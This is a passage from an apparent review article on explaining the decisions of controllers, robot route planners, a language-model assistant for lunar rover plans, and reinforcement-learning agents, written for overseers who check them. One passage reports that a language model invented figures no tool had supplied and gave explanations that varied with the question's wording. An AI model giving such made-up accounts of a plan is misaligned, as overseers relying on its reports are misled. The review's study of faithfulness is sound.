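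An overseer can't check such a prediction by waiting, because the greenhouse won't reach 28 degrees if the cooling works. She can compare the forecast with the actual sunshine. Errors in the controller's model are harder to find, because re-solving the problem uses the same model.

### What the scores measure

Naagarajan and colleagues tested the method on 176 scenarios from a simulated greenhouse, a building's heating and cooling system, and a chemical process. Their main measure was answer correctness, a score from 0 to 1. Software calculates the score by comparing the meaning and facts of each explanation with those of a reference answer written by people.

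| Method | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Without the physical graph | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
| Without past data | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| Without multipliers | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |

The full method scored 54 per cent higher than LIME in the greenhouse but only 14 per cent higher on the chemical process. The researchers conclude that every source of evidence is essential. The greenhouse and building results fit that conclusion, but on the chemical process, removing the past data slightly raised the score, and removing either of the other two sources lowered it by less than 4 per cent.

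A high score means an explanation resembles what the annotators wrote. If they gave a plausible reason that the controller didn't act on, a faithful explanation would get a lower score. A more direct measure would be how often relaxing the limit named in the explanation changed the action.

The paper also reports that calibrating the multiplier thresholds for each system raises the score to about 0.88. This applies to the building (from 0.394 to 0.894) and the chemical process (from 0.406 to 0.880), but not to the greenhouse, whose comfort limits have no multipliers to compare with a threshold. The building result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that using the greenhouse's thresholds lowers the building's score by at most 1 per cent. Until someone resolves this, the lower scores are safer to rely on.

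Seven experts also rated the explanations on a five-point scale, with averages of 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. In direct comparisons, they chose the method over LIME between 62 and 68 per cent of the time, depending on the question. But they barely agreed about accuracy, with a score of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes it doubtful that a single reference answer can settle whether an explanation is accurate. The panel consisted of four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists, and the researchers leave studies of operators' decisions to future work.

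The method's most serious failure is that it sometimes describes a preventive action, the kind it was designed to explain, as a reaction to current conditions. This can happen, for example, when heating starts before sunrise because of a predicted drop in temperature. The researchers report misattribution rates of up to 45 per cent in the greenhouse, 30 per cent for the chemical process and 15 per cent in the building. They blame the past data, which favour recent changes over forecasts and contain too few rare events, such as cold snaps.

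The theoretical guarantee that the multipliers identify exactly the active limits is also restricted to convex problems (those in which any local optimum is also the best solution overall) that meet some further conditions. The greenhouse model is not convex, so its solver may stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. Even in convex problems, the limit with the largest multiplier isn't necessarily the main cause. Multipliers in euros per degree and euros per unit of humidity are not directly comparable, and dividing each by its threshold makes the ranking depend on the choice of thresholds.

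### Explaining a learned copy of the controller

Solving the problem again can be slow for larger systems. Lee and Mitrai (2026), in *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems*, instead train a neural network to predict the controller's solution, then look for the parts of the problem that most affect the prediction. They tested this on a chemical reactor whose controller sets the inlet flow, using 10,000 solved problems to train and test the network.

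In the one problem Lee and Mitrai explain in detail, the network's predictions differed from the solver's flow rates by an average of 2.4 per cent. The solution had reached the limit on how fast the flow could fall, but not the limit on how fast it could rise. Yet for the first flow rate, the explanation gave the limit on rising a slightly higher score (0.90 against 0.85). A limit that the solution hasn't reached can usually be relaxed without changing the solution, so it is a poor reason for the controller's choice. The explanation may still be a good account of the network's prediction, which Lee and Mitrai acknowledge is what their method explains.

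### A ship that turns early

Some predictive controllers compare a fixed list of options, which makes their choices easier to explain. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) studies a ship's collision-avoidance system that works this way. The system simulates a set of manoeuvres, each with its own change of speed and course, and adds up seven costs for each one, including collision risk, breaches of the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, and deviation from the planned course. It follows the lowest-cost manoeuvre for five seconds, then repeats the calculation.

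The explanation compares the chosen manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. It reports the criterion on which the chosen manoeuvre improves most, in terms navigators use, such as how close the ships will pass. The planner has already scored every option on these criteria, so the explanation is faithful and doesn't require another run. But it is one-sided, because it omits the criteria on which the chosen manoeuvre does worse. If a turn gave more clearance but took the ship far off course, the officer would read only about the clearance.

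Four experienced officers watched recordings of four encounters and decided whether to accept the system's proposal. All four accepted it in the first two. In the third, with two ships approaching head-on, three of them declined. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules. The planner's model didn't include agreeing an exception with another ship, so an explanation based on its costs couldn't address their alternative.

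The officers found the explanations useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide. Their answers also suggested a higher workload, and one officer ignored the explanation in the first encounter because the trajectory was clear enough. Every officer saw explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations changed anyone's decision.

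### Which input is serving which limit

Refineries and chemical plants often split predictive control into two stages. A linear program first chooses the most profitable steady operating point, and a second stage moves the plant towards it. When the program does something unexpected, such as cutting the feed rate, staff may have to search through large tables to find out why. Siang and O'Connor (2025) warn in *Explainable LP-MPC* that operators who find no satisfactory answer may switch off the entire controller.

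Their method shows which input is serving which limit. An *input* is something the controller can set, such as a steam flow, and an *output* is something it can only influence, such as a product's purity. Normally, if two outputs are at their limits, two inputs must be free to hold them there. If **G** is the matrix of the free inputs' effects on these outputs and **c** lists the costs of changing the inputs, the shadow prices of the limits are

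**λ**ᵀ = **c**ᵀ**G**⁻¹.

Each shadow price is therefore a sum with one term per input, and the method treats each term as that input's contribution. The table gives the contributions in one of their examples, with signs adjusted so that positive numbers add to the size of the price:

| | Limit on output 1 | Limit on output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 81.37 | 1.02 |
| Input 2 | −25.14 | 0.94 |
| Size of the shadow price | 56.22 | 1.95 |

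Input 1 contributes most to both prices, but the method assigns each output a different input. It divides each column by its largest entry and chooses the pairing with the highest total. Pairing input 1 with output 1 and input 2 with output 2 scores 1 + 0.92 = 1.92, while the opposite pairing scores 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The operator therefore learns that input 1 is holding output 1 at its limit and input 2 is holding output 2 at its limit.

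Siang and O'Connor applied this to every minute of a 200-day period for an industrial controller with 30 inputs and 63 outputs. One input served the same limit 99.4 per cent of the time. Another was stuck at its own lower limit, unable to serve any output, for 55.5 per cent of the time, and engineers would want to know why. A third served an unusual limit for 0.001 per cent of the time, or about three minutes.

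Colours can show operators whether the current pairings match the controller's design. In a distillation column, for example, the steam flow normally controls the purity of the product leaving the bottom. If the display instead pairs the steam with the pressure drop across the column, the column may be flooding, which would explain why the controller is cutting the steam.

A pairing simplifies what the solver does. In the example with two inputs, input 2 accounts for slightly less than half of output 2's shadow price, so saying that input 2 serves that limit leaves out the larger contribution. Pairings can also change when a cost changes sign, even if the operating point stays the same. The method assumes unique shadow prices, an assumption that fails when limits coincide, as they did for the generator and its power line.

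There is no accepted way to check whether a pairing is correct. Siang and O'Connor chose their way of scaling the contributions because it most consistently produced pairings that made engineering sense, so agreement with engineers' expectations is weak evidence that the pairings are faithful. A sudden change in the pairings is still a useful reason to inspect the plant.

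## A mobile robot and a lunar rover: explaining routes

A mobile robot has to deliver a package to a room at the far end of an office building. The direct route passes private offices and several obstacles, and the robot takes a longer public corridor instead. Its plan is a list of several hundred positions, and an overseer who asks why it doesn't take the direct route would learn almost nothing from any one of them.

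The causal links in a path don't help her. The robot has to be at position 212 before it can move to position 213, so the procedure for recovering links would give the explanation that it goes to 212 in order to reach 213, and so on to the room. That explanation would also fit the direct route. The positions also have no names, so it is hard to ask about one.

A position affects the choice of path only through the total cost, so to explain one position, the system has to compare whole paths. Suppose a path runs from (0, 0) to (4, 0) with one point in between, and its cost is the sum of the squared distances between neighbouring points. With the middle point at (2, 0), the cost is 4 + 4 = 8. At (2, 1) it is 5 + 5 = 10. The planner picks (2, 0), although no later step depends on anything that happens there. If an obstacle covers (2, 0), and the planner moves the point to (2, 1), it does so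 because every other allowed path costs at least 10.

### Questions about a robot's movements

A *motion planner* computes the positions and joint angles that take a robot from a start to a goal. Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, divide questions about its output into two groups. Either the planner has failed and the user wants to know why, or it has returned path A when the user expected path B. They list six kinds of answer:

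| Kind of answer | Example | What the system has to search |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A costs less than B | nothing, if both paths are allowed |
| Constraint | B would hit the table | sets of constraints to drop |
| Algorithm setting | the planner would have found B with more time | time limits, starting guesses |
| Robot design | the arm is too short for B | arm lengths, weights |
| Environment | a cabinet blocks B | possible changes to the room |
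| Clarification | B is impossible, but C is close to it | allowed paths near B |

They built two planners that produce some of these answers. One uses numerical optimisation. It starts from a guessed path, usually a straight line, and adjusts all the points together until no small change reduces the cost. The other samples random positions, joins them into a tree of possible movements, and keeps improving its best path until time runs out.

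In one test of the first planner, a simulated robot has to grasp a handle. It reaches the handle along a curve, and a hypothetical user asks why it doesn't approach from the front. The system answers in four steps:

1. The user sets two points on the path she expected, and the system fills in the rest to make path B.
2. The system checks B against the constraints and finds that the robot would hit an object behind it.
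3. Starting from B, it looks for an allowed path C nearby. It minimises the path's ordinary cost plus α Σₜ‖ξ(t) − ξ_B(t)‖², where ξ(t) is the robot's configuration at point *t* of the new path and ξ_B(t) is its configuration at the same point of B. The number α sets how strongly the system prefers to stay close to B.
4. It compares the costs of A and C. If A costs less, that is the answer. If not, it replies that the planner would have needed a starting guess closer to C.

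Here A has the lower cost. The answer gives neither the size of the difference nor a reason for it, so the user learns even less than the warehouse overseer, who saw how many minutes her alternative would add.

The answer also doesn't fully explain how the planner reached A. The planner improved a straight line until it arrived at A, and never compared A with C. A's lower cost justifies the route, but the planner ended up there because of where it started. C may not be the best frontal approach either, since a large α holds it close to the path the user sketched. The system could check this by solving the problem again from C without the extra term.

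The other three tests concern failures and a missed path:

- The planner could not reach a water tap while obeying a speed limit. After trying different combinations of constraints, the system answered that the problem would be solvable without the speed limit and with the target 0.15 metres away. It selects such answers by weighing the path's cost, the number of constraints kept and the distance from the target. The dropped constraints therefore don't necessarily belong to a conflict set, and one may have been harmless.
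- The planner could not move an arm from above a table to below it. Random starting guesses eventually produced one that worked, and the system offered this as the explanation.
- The sampling planner went round one side of a table, and the user expected the other. Given about 30 seconds instead of 10, it found a path close to hers. A planner of this kind replaces its path only with a cheaper one, so the answer concedes that her path was better.

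The researchers showed these examples to 29 people with experience of motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each explanation, compared with a neutral 4 for the reasons existing planners give when they fail. This compares four chosen examples with general experience, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform in use. In more specific criticisms, three people asked why the planner didn't try several starting guesses from the outset, and three wanted to know why the other path took longer to find, for example whether it went through a narrow gap.

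### What experts say, and what they find useful

Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *How experts explain motion planner output*, report a broader questionnaire, also with 29 experts. Most of the explanations about the planning method, such as its time limits or parameter settings, came up when the researchers asked why planners typically fail or return unexpected paths. When they asked which explanations a planner could usefully provide, many answers were about the problem instead, such as how close an object was or how cluttered the room was. The researchers take this difference as a sign that explanations are more useful when they refer to the problem.

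In one question, a planner had returned path A although B was better. Experts suggested that the cause might be too few samples, badly chosen weights, an object hidden from view, or chance. Chance is a faithful explanation for a planner that samples at random, since another run with the same settings might return B. An overseer could act on that explanation by running the planner again.

### Changing the ground until the other route wins

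Another way to explain a route is to describe a change to the map. In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021) divide a walkable area into patches and label each one easy or hard. In most of their examples, the planner counts a metre of easy ground as 1 and a metre of hard ground as 8. If a user asks why the planner didn't choose her route, the system finds the smallest number of patches whose labels would have to change for her route to become the best. This is a weak counterfactual explanation because her route only has to tie for best.

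Suppose a staircase has five hard patches, each a metre long, and a flat detour is 30 metres long. The stairs have a path cost of 40 and the detour 30. Relabelling one patch as easy lowers the figure for the stairs to 33, and relabelling two lowers it to 26, so the smallest explanation is that the stairs would be the better route if two of the patches were easy. Any two of the five would do, so there are ten equally small explanations, and none is as natural as "the stairs are slow". One of the researchers' own examples had 22 equally small explanations, each changing 37 patches.

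To find such changes quickly, the researchers add competing routes one at a time, as in the exact method for integer programs. Their method found an explanation with 14 changes in 0.5 seconds. For comparison, they adapted the search that Chakraborti and colleagues had developed for model reconciliation with symbolic planners. It found the same answers whenever it finished within an hour, but it was far too slow for long explanations, taking 49 minutes on the 14-change problem.

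Nineteen people with planning experience then guessed which of two routes on a map was faster. They had to infer how quickly the robot crossed each type of ground, using the explanations they saw after each guess. Median accuracy was 80 per cent when the explanation gave one smallest set of changes, and 65 per cent when it gave either a plain comparison of costs or every smallest set, of which there were up to 27. Only 12 or 13 people saw each version, so these differences are tentative, but they suggest that showing every set can be less useful than showing one.

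Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) apply similar methods to road routes, where the changes can involve closures, one-way streets, speed limits and congestion. Users can also ask their system why the fastest route doesn't pass through a given point. This suits an overseer who has one place in mind and would find it tedious to draw an entire route.

### What the robot gave up

The robot in the office building aims to arrive soon, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) explains the robot's route by showing what it would have gained and lost on each aim by going another way. The planner uses a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. The planner minimises a weighted sum of the aims' expected values.

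Suppose the robot's planner counts a minute as 1 euro, a collision as 20 euros and each private area it crosses as 3 euros:

| Route | Travel time | Expected collisions | Private areas | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor at full speed (chosen) | 15 minutes | 0.1 | 0 | 17 euros |
| Direct route | 10 minutes | 0.5 | 2 | 26 euros |
| Corridor, slowing down near obstacles | 18 minutes | 0 | 0 | 18 euros |

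To find the alternatives, the system solves the problem again for each aim, requiring a noticeable improvement on that aim. Requiring a shorter travel time gives the direct route, and requiring fewer collisions gives the slower trip along the corridor. The chosen route crosses no private areas, so the system reports that it is already the best in this respect. For the direct route, the system explains that the robot could arrive 5 minutes sooner, but that this would add 0.4 expected collisions and take it through two private areas, and that the time saved isn't worth it.

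The slower trip "isn't worth it" only at the prices the planner assigns. From the figures in the explanation, an overseer who puts the cost of a collision at 50 euros can work out that the chosen route costs her 20 euros and the slower trip 18, so the robot has picked the wrong route for her.

The system can still miss a route an overseer would prefer, because it shows at most one alternative per aim and judges the remaining aims by the planner's own weights. If her priorities differ from those weights in several ways, she might find that none of the alternatives shown beats the chosen route, although another one would. If the required improvement is too small, the alternatives will barely differ from the chosen route.

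The method also relies on someone having described each aim in terms people understand. People understand minutes, but a total "intrusiveness" of 7 would mean nothing to most of them. For such measures, the system counts locations instead, reporting, for example, that the robot will be somewhat intrusive at two of them.

### Spotting a route that serves the wrong priorities

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people judge a route. They recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded seven whose answers failed a validity check. Each participant received a list of prices for time, collisions and intrusiveness, and had to decide whether the robot's proposed route was the best one at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities.

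Everyone saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in the explanation group also saw one to three alternatives with the trade-offs, and the 49 in the control group didn't. Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. For a typical participant and scenario, the researchers' statistical model implies the following chances of being correct:

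| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's priorities match the participant's | 68 per cent | 89 per cent |
| Robot's priorities differ | 44 per cent | 75 per cent |

The second row matters most to an overseer. Without explanations, people facing an unsuitable route did worse than chance. Their confidence was about the same whether or not the priorities matched, so it did not indicate when they were likely to be wrong. Explanations raised both their accuracy and their confidence, the latter by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

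Unlike the studies of the coffee agent and the home theatre, this experiment included plans that participants should have rejected. But participants had exact prices, while real overseers rarely know what dollar value they place on avoiding a collision. The explanations also supplied the alternatives to which participants could apply those prices. Much of the benefit may come from seeing these alternatives, and little from the sentences that justify rejecting them.

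*Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* describes a system that guesses the person's priorities instead. If the robot avoids crowds and the system assumes the person expects the shortest route, it plans both routes and compares their crowding and distance. The explanation focuses on how the two objectives differ. It would not address the person's concern if they cared about something else, such as keeping to well-lit corridors.

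### A rover with 24 hours to drill

Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, put a language model between a route planner and the scientists who have to check its plans. They based their simulator on VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near the Moon's pole. The simulated rover has about 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach an exit point. Drilling takes 5.5 hours per site, which leaves 7.5 hours for everything else. The low sun interferes with the navigation cameras when the rover drives towards or directly away from it, so the rover's speed depends on its heading.

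The planner works in stages:

1. It scores places on a map by their expected scientific value and by how uncertain that value is, then keeps ten candidates.
2. It tries every way of choosing and ordering three of the ten, 720 in all, and picks the allowed combination with the shortest expected time.
3. *Monte Carlo tree search* decides the order of visits, including any extra places the scientists have requested. It simulates many possible sequences with random driving speeds, averages their rewards and spends more simulations on the promising ones.
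4. Between sites, a grid search called A\* finds a path around craters and rocks.
5. The planner fills spare time with detours to survey more ground.

The planner adds points for events such as drilling a site and subtracts points for elapsed time, with a penalty that grows sharply near the 24-hour limit. Unlike the optimiser in the handle example, it maximises the total by search and doesn't adjust the whole route by following a gradient. The planner is therefore closer to symbolic search than its continuous speeds and probabilities might suggest.

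The language model leaves the planning to a separate planner. It calls tools that run this planner with a different start time, map, region, set of drill sites or order of visits. Another tool simulates the current plan many times to estimate the risk of running late. The model can also look up mission documents and the planner's source code and output. Its instructions require every factual claim to come from one of these sources or from the user's question.

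The original plan takes 20.15 hours, and 99.5 per cent of 200 simulated runs finished within the limit. If a scientist asks how much margin this leaves, the assistant can answer 3.85 hours. If she asks for one specific alternative order of sites, the planner returns a route of 24.45 hours, which is over the limit.

### How often the assistant was right

Ho and colleagues wrote 115 queries of the kind a science team might ask and ran each one four times. They compared the full assistant with three reduced versions. The figures below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the writer, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judging the answers:

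| | Language model alone | With instructions | With instructions and tools | With documents as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are faithful | 26.7% | 56.1% | 72.6% | 90.9% |
| Correctly answered, refused or asked for clarification | 78.0% | 33.7% | 50.0% | 79.1% |
| Used the expected tools and settings | – | – | 20.9% | 46.8% |

A claim is faithful if the planner's data or the tools' output supports it. The instructions alone doubled the faithfulness figure, though they gave the model no new information. The model probably made fewer claims, since it also became much worse at deciding when to answer.

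The full assistant used all the expected tools and settings for only 46.8 per cent of queries. Ho and colleagues point out that it might still reach the right answer with a different combination of tools and settings. But it could also run the wrong scenario and report the result accurately, and its claims would still count as faithful. An overseer needs to see which scenario the assistant ran, just as the conflict explainer shows users how it has interpreted their question.

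When the researchers swapped the models' roles, so that Opus wrote and GPT-5.4 judged, the full assistant's faithfulness was only 65.3 per cent. But GPT-5.4 agreed with the researchers' own labels half the time, slightly worse than chance (κ = −0.095, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Opus agreed with them 87.8 per cent of the time, with a κ of 0.621, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.6. Human labels therefore give some support to the 90.9 per cent but almost none to the 65.3 per cent, so comparing the two figures can't show which model writes more faithful answers.

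The researchers found that Opus tended to add invented details. For example, its answer about the margin included a contribution of 1.4 hours from the third drilling segment, a number that no tool had supplied.

The assistant was least reliable when asked only for an explanation. It was consistently accurate when it could look up a fact or run a scenario. For questions such as "why does the path do this?", its explanation changed with the wording. When asked how the planner weighs ice against uncertainty, it sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes answered that uncertainty only breaks ties. Many failures involved planner features missing from the documents, such as the zigzag course the rover takes when it has to drive towards the sun.

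Most categories in the query bank cover comparisons, risk estimates and lookups, so the 90.9 per cent figure mainly measures how well the assistant reports results. The assistant was not tested with scientists to see whether its answers helped them approve or reject a plan.

### Forcing a different order

Ho and colleagues claim that earlier methods for explaining plans, including contrastive questions and model reconciliation, depend on discrete, labelled actions and states. They write that these methods "do not transfer" to planners with continuous, uncertain dynamics, such as their own.

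Their own tool for forcing a site order is a counterexample. It follows the warehouse procedure, with the scientist's order of sites as the constraint. Sarwar, who used the same procedure for hybrid systems, notes that a contrastive answer is simpler to produce than a full causal analysis. Another of the assistant's tools lets scientists choose drill sites. If the rover can't visit all of them, the tool suggests replacing one, much as a correction set identifies what to give up.

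The claim is partly true. The tool can accept a question about the order of sites because the upper level of the planner is discrete and labelled. None of the tools accepts a question about why the rover swings left between the second and third sites. That bend might come from the grid search, or from a detour added afterwards, in which case comparing visiting orders would not explain it. In their paper on the experts' questionnaire, Brandão and colleagues are more cautious, writing that few existing explanation methods carry over *directly* to motion planning.

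The procedure stays the same under uncertainty, but a good answer contains different information. When speeds are random, two plans that differ by a few minutes may be equally good in practice, so comparing how often each order finishes within 24 hours would be more informative. The assistant's risk tool could calculate this for both.

The comparison still doesn't explain why the forced order takes 4.3 hours longer. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptive answers, such as "this truck has to take a longer route", from causal ones, such as "this truck is too heavy for the bridge". To find a cause, they remove a restriction from both problems and measure how much the gap shrinks. If *D* is the original gap and *D*′ the gap that remains, the restriction accounts for 1 − *D*′/*D* of the difference.

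For the rover, the restriction could be the sun's effect on speed. Suppose that without it the original order took 18 hours and the forced order 18.5. The gap would shrink from 4.3 hours to 0.5, so the sun would account for 1 − 0.5/4.3, or 88 per cent, of the difference. Krarup and colleagues asked 20 people to explain differences between plans, including why a rover takes longer by one path than another, and found that people do explain them by mentally removing restrictions. The test needs a planner that someone can rerun and a model whose restrictions they can name and switch off, but it doesn't need named positions along the route.

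### Narrating the optimiser's progress

Memery, Denamganai and colleagues (2025), in *xInv*, explain how an optimiser arrived at its result rather than comparing finished routes. Their main example is a railway line that has to connect two places with a short travel time and a low construction cost. A set of control points determines the curve of the track, and obstacles such as ponds and buildings slow the train or make construction more expensive. At each step of this gradient-based optimisation, the optimiser calculates how moving each control point slightly would change the combined total of travel time and construction cost, then moves all the points a little in the direction that reduces it.

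The researchers modified the software to record, at each step, what happened to the simulated train, how time and cost changed, and how far each control point moved. Templates turn the numbers into phrases, for instance that a control point moved very slightly east-southeast and still has a small sandbox nearby. A language model summarises each step and then combines the summaries into a description of the whole run.

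Such a description can show how the optimiser progressed. The railway problem has many routes that no small change can improve, and which one the optimiser reaches depends partly on the starting route. A record of the run might show that the optimiser never tried the other side of a pond, which would help someone decide whether to start again from a different route.

The record doesn't explain why the final route is better than one the overseer has in mind. Two optimisers could reach the same route through different steps, which would produce different descriptions of it. The record also lists obstacles near a control point without establishing that they caused it to move. The language model tends to add motives. In one conversation, it described a route as "skillfully avoiding" obstacles, when the optimiser had only reduced a sum.

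The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Language models used them to predict which of 12 obstacles would be the most beneficial to remove. All the models beat random guessing. But they also received the positions of the obstacles and the track, and the researchers didn't test them without a description, so the result doesn't show that the descriptions helped.
- A language model had to pick the optimiser's final control points over a randomly altered version. It was almost always right once the alterations were moderately large.
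- Fifty people rated how well a description matched pictures of the correct run and of a run with the obstacles rearranged. They rated the correct one significantly higher. Among the slowest third of responses, the median ratings were 4 and 2 out of 5.

The last two tests show that a description contains enough information to identify its run. An overseer judging the railway line needs to know whether another route would be better, and no test covered that.

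In another conversation, a user asked which obstacle it would help most to remove. The assistant removed each one in turn, reran the optimiser and identified a small lamp. Because this answer came from solving the altered problems, the assistant could have found it without any record of the original run.

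## Trained policies and language-model agents: explaining plans without a stated model

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid to get each one onto a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. A symbolic planner could search through named pushes, and its plan would contain causal links. A neural network can also learn to play well, but it only converts numbers describing the grid into a move up, down, left or right. If an overseer asks why it pushed a box left, there may be no preconditions, goals or rejected alternatives to look up.

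The optimisation happened earlier, during training. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and training gradually adjusts its network's weights to increase those rewards. The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation. In Sokoban, for example, each step may lower the reward by 0.1 points during training. This penalty shapes the weights, but the trained network needn't contain a copy of it. The penalty explains why training favoured short routes, but not necessarily how the network selects one.

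Adding a constraint and planning again, as the warehouse service does, may not be possible with a trained policy. Retraining with a different reward would produce a different network, whose choices wouldn't show why the first one acted as it did.

### Splitting a reward into reasons

Many agents learn a *Q-value* for each action: the total future reward they can expect if they take that action now and follow their policy afterwards. A single number doesn't show whether a racing car swerved to reach the finish sooner or to avoid a crash. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed training the agent to predict each type of reward separately. If *Q*_c(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward of type *c* for action *a* in situation *s*, then

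*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_c *Q*_c(*s*, *a*).

Suppose a spacecraft trying to land fires its left engine, and the overseer asks why it didn't leave the engines off. The differences between the two actions might be:

| Type of reward | Advantage of firing the engine |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a crash | +9 |
| Landing safely | +4 |
| Keeping a steady angle | +1 |
| Staying close to the landing pad | −10 |
| Saving fuel | −1 |

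Firing the engine is better by 3 points overall. To shorten the explanation, the method finds the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages, which total 11 points. Avoiding a crash contributes only 9, but adding the safe landing brings the advantages to 13. The method then shows that both are needed, because the distance from the pad alone outweighs the 9 points for avoiding a crash. The resulting explanation is that firing the engine makes a crash less likely and a safe landing more likely, which together outweigh drifting away from the pad.

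This resembles the trade-offs that Sukkerd and colleagues used to explain a robot's route, but the foil is a single action instead of a complete plan. The comparison assumes that the agent returns to its usual policy immediately after that action. The explanation also needs meaningful reward types, which someone has to define before training.

### An agent that walks into a wall

Separate predictions can be wrong even when they determine the action. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three training methods on a grid containing cliffs, gold, a monster and a treasure that is worth 15 points and ends the game when reached. The grid was small enough for the researchers to calculate the true value of every action.

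An agent trained with an older method reached the square directly below the treasure, then kept moving right into the edge of the grid until time ran out, collecting neither the treasure nor the gold. Its separate predictions for the two rewards showed why. Moving up would collect the treasure and end the game, leaving the gold behind. The predicted total for moving right included both rewards, because the treasure prediction was calculated as if the agent would fetch the treasure next, and the gold prediction as if it would fetch the gold next.

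The fault lies in how the method learns. After an action leads to situation *s*′ with reward *r*_c, the older method moves *Q*_c towards

*r*_c + γ max_a′ *Q*_c(*s*′, *a*′),

where γ (0.99 in the experiment) makes later rewards count slightly less. Each type of reward therefore assumes its own favourite next action. The corrected method uses

*r*_c + γ *Q*_c(*s*′, *a*⁺),

where *a*⁺ is the next action with the highest *total* value. All the predictions now describe the same future. In the experiment, the corrected method learned the best policy and its predictions almost matched the true values. The researchers also proved that the predictions converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table, but this proof doesn't cover the neural networks that larger problems require.

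"The agent moves right because of the gold" is a faithful explanation of the faulty agent's move, because its prediction of gold did determine the move, even though that prediction is false. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that such explanations can mislead, but this one also revealed the fault. An overseer would need to compare the agent's predictions with what it then does.

Later research has produced many other ways to make policies readable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. In 54 of them, people can interpret the policy's own structure, such as rules or a decision tree. Another 34 fit a readable copy to an opaque policy. This raises the same doubt as the learned copy of the reactor controller, because the explanation describes the copy and not the original policy. Three papers combine a symbolic planner,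 which chooses named actions, with trained policies that carry them out. Causal links could explain the order of the named actions in such a system, but not the individual movements.

### Reading a plan from inside the network

An opaque network may still form a plan internally. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for one in an agent that had learned Sokoban without being given a model of how the game works. The agent's network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board, and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

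The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take the network's internal numbers as input, to predict two things about each square. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. A probe for one square has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a plan itself. Probes that received the board instead of the network's numbers did far worse.

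When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly trace connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately.

A probe can predict an action from information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. To redirect the agent, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved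 the level by that route.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe patterns | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's own route, random patterns | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Route of a box, probe patterns | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Route of a box, random patterns | 32% | 31% | 4% |

This is good evidence that the decoded plan influences behaviour, particularly for the agent's own route. The evidence is weaker for boxes in the first layer. Random patterns also varied widely in their success, and the 200 levels of each type were rotated and reflected versions of only 25 designs.

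An overseer could use the arrows to spot a bad push before it happens. The arrows also help explain what a push is for by showing which target the box is heading towards. They don't show why the network selected that target or route.

### Short routes without a step cost

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how a network of the same type selects a route. They found that the network stores its plan in particular *channels*, each holding one number per square. For example, a channel for pushing boxes down is active on squares where the agent will push a box down.

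The network has 96 channels, and the researchers classified 59 as storing parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still caused a 41.3 per cent drop, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

Reading the channels directly also showed that the earlier probes had given some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Attempts to make the agent take a different action succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time when researchers changed the channels for its own movement, compared with 20.7 per cent when they used a probe. For box movements, the success rates were closer, at 86.3 per cent for the channels and 82.5 per cent for a probe.

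The network builds a route by extending partial paths a few squares in each round of computation. When two paths compete, the more active one suppresses the other. A short path usually connects a box to a target first, so the network usually chooses it. In one level with two equally good routes, a slight bias in the weights towards moving down determined the choice.

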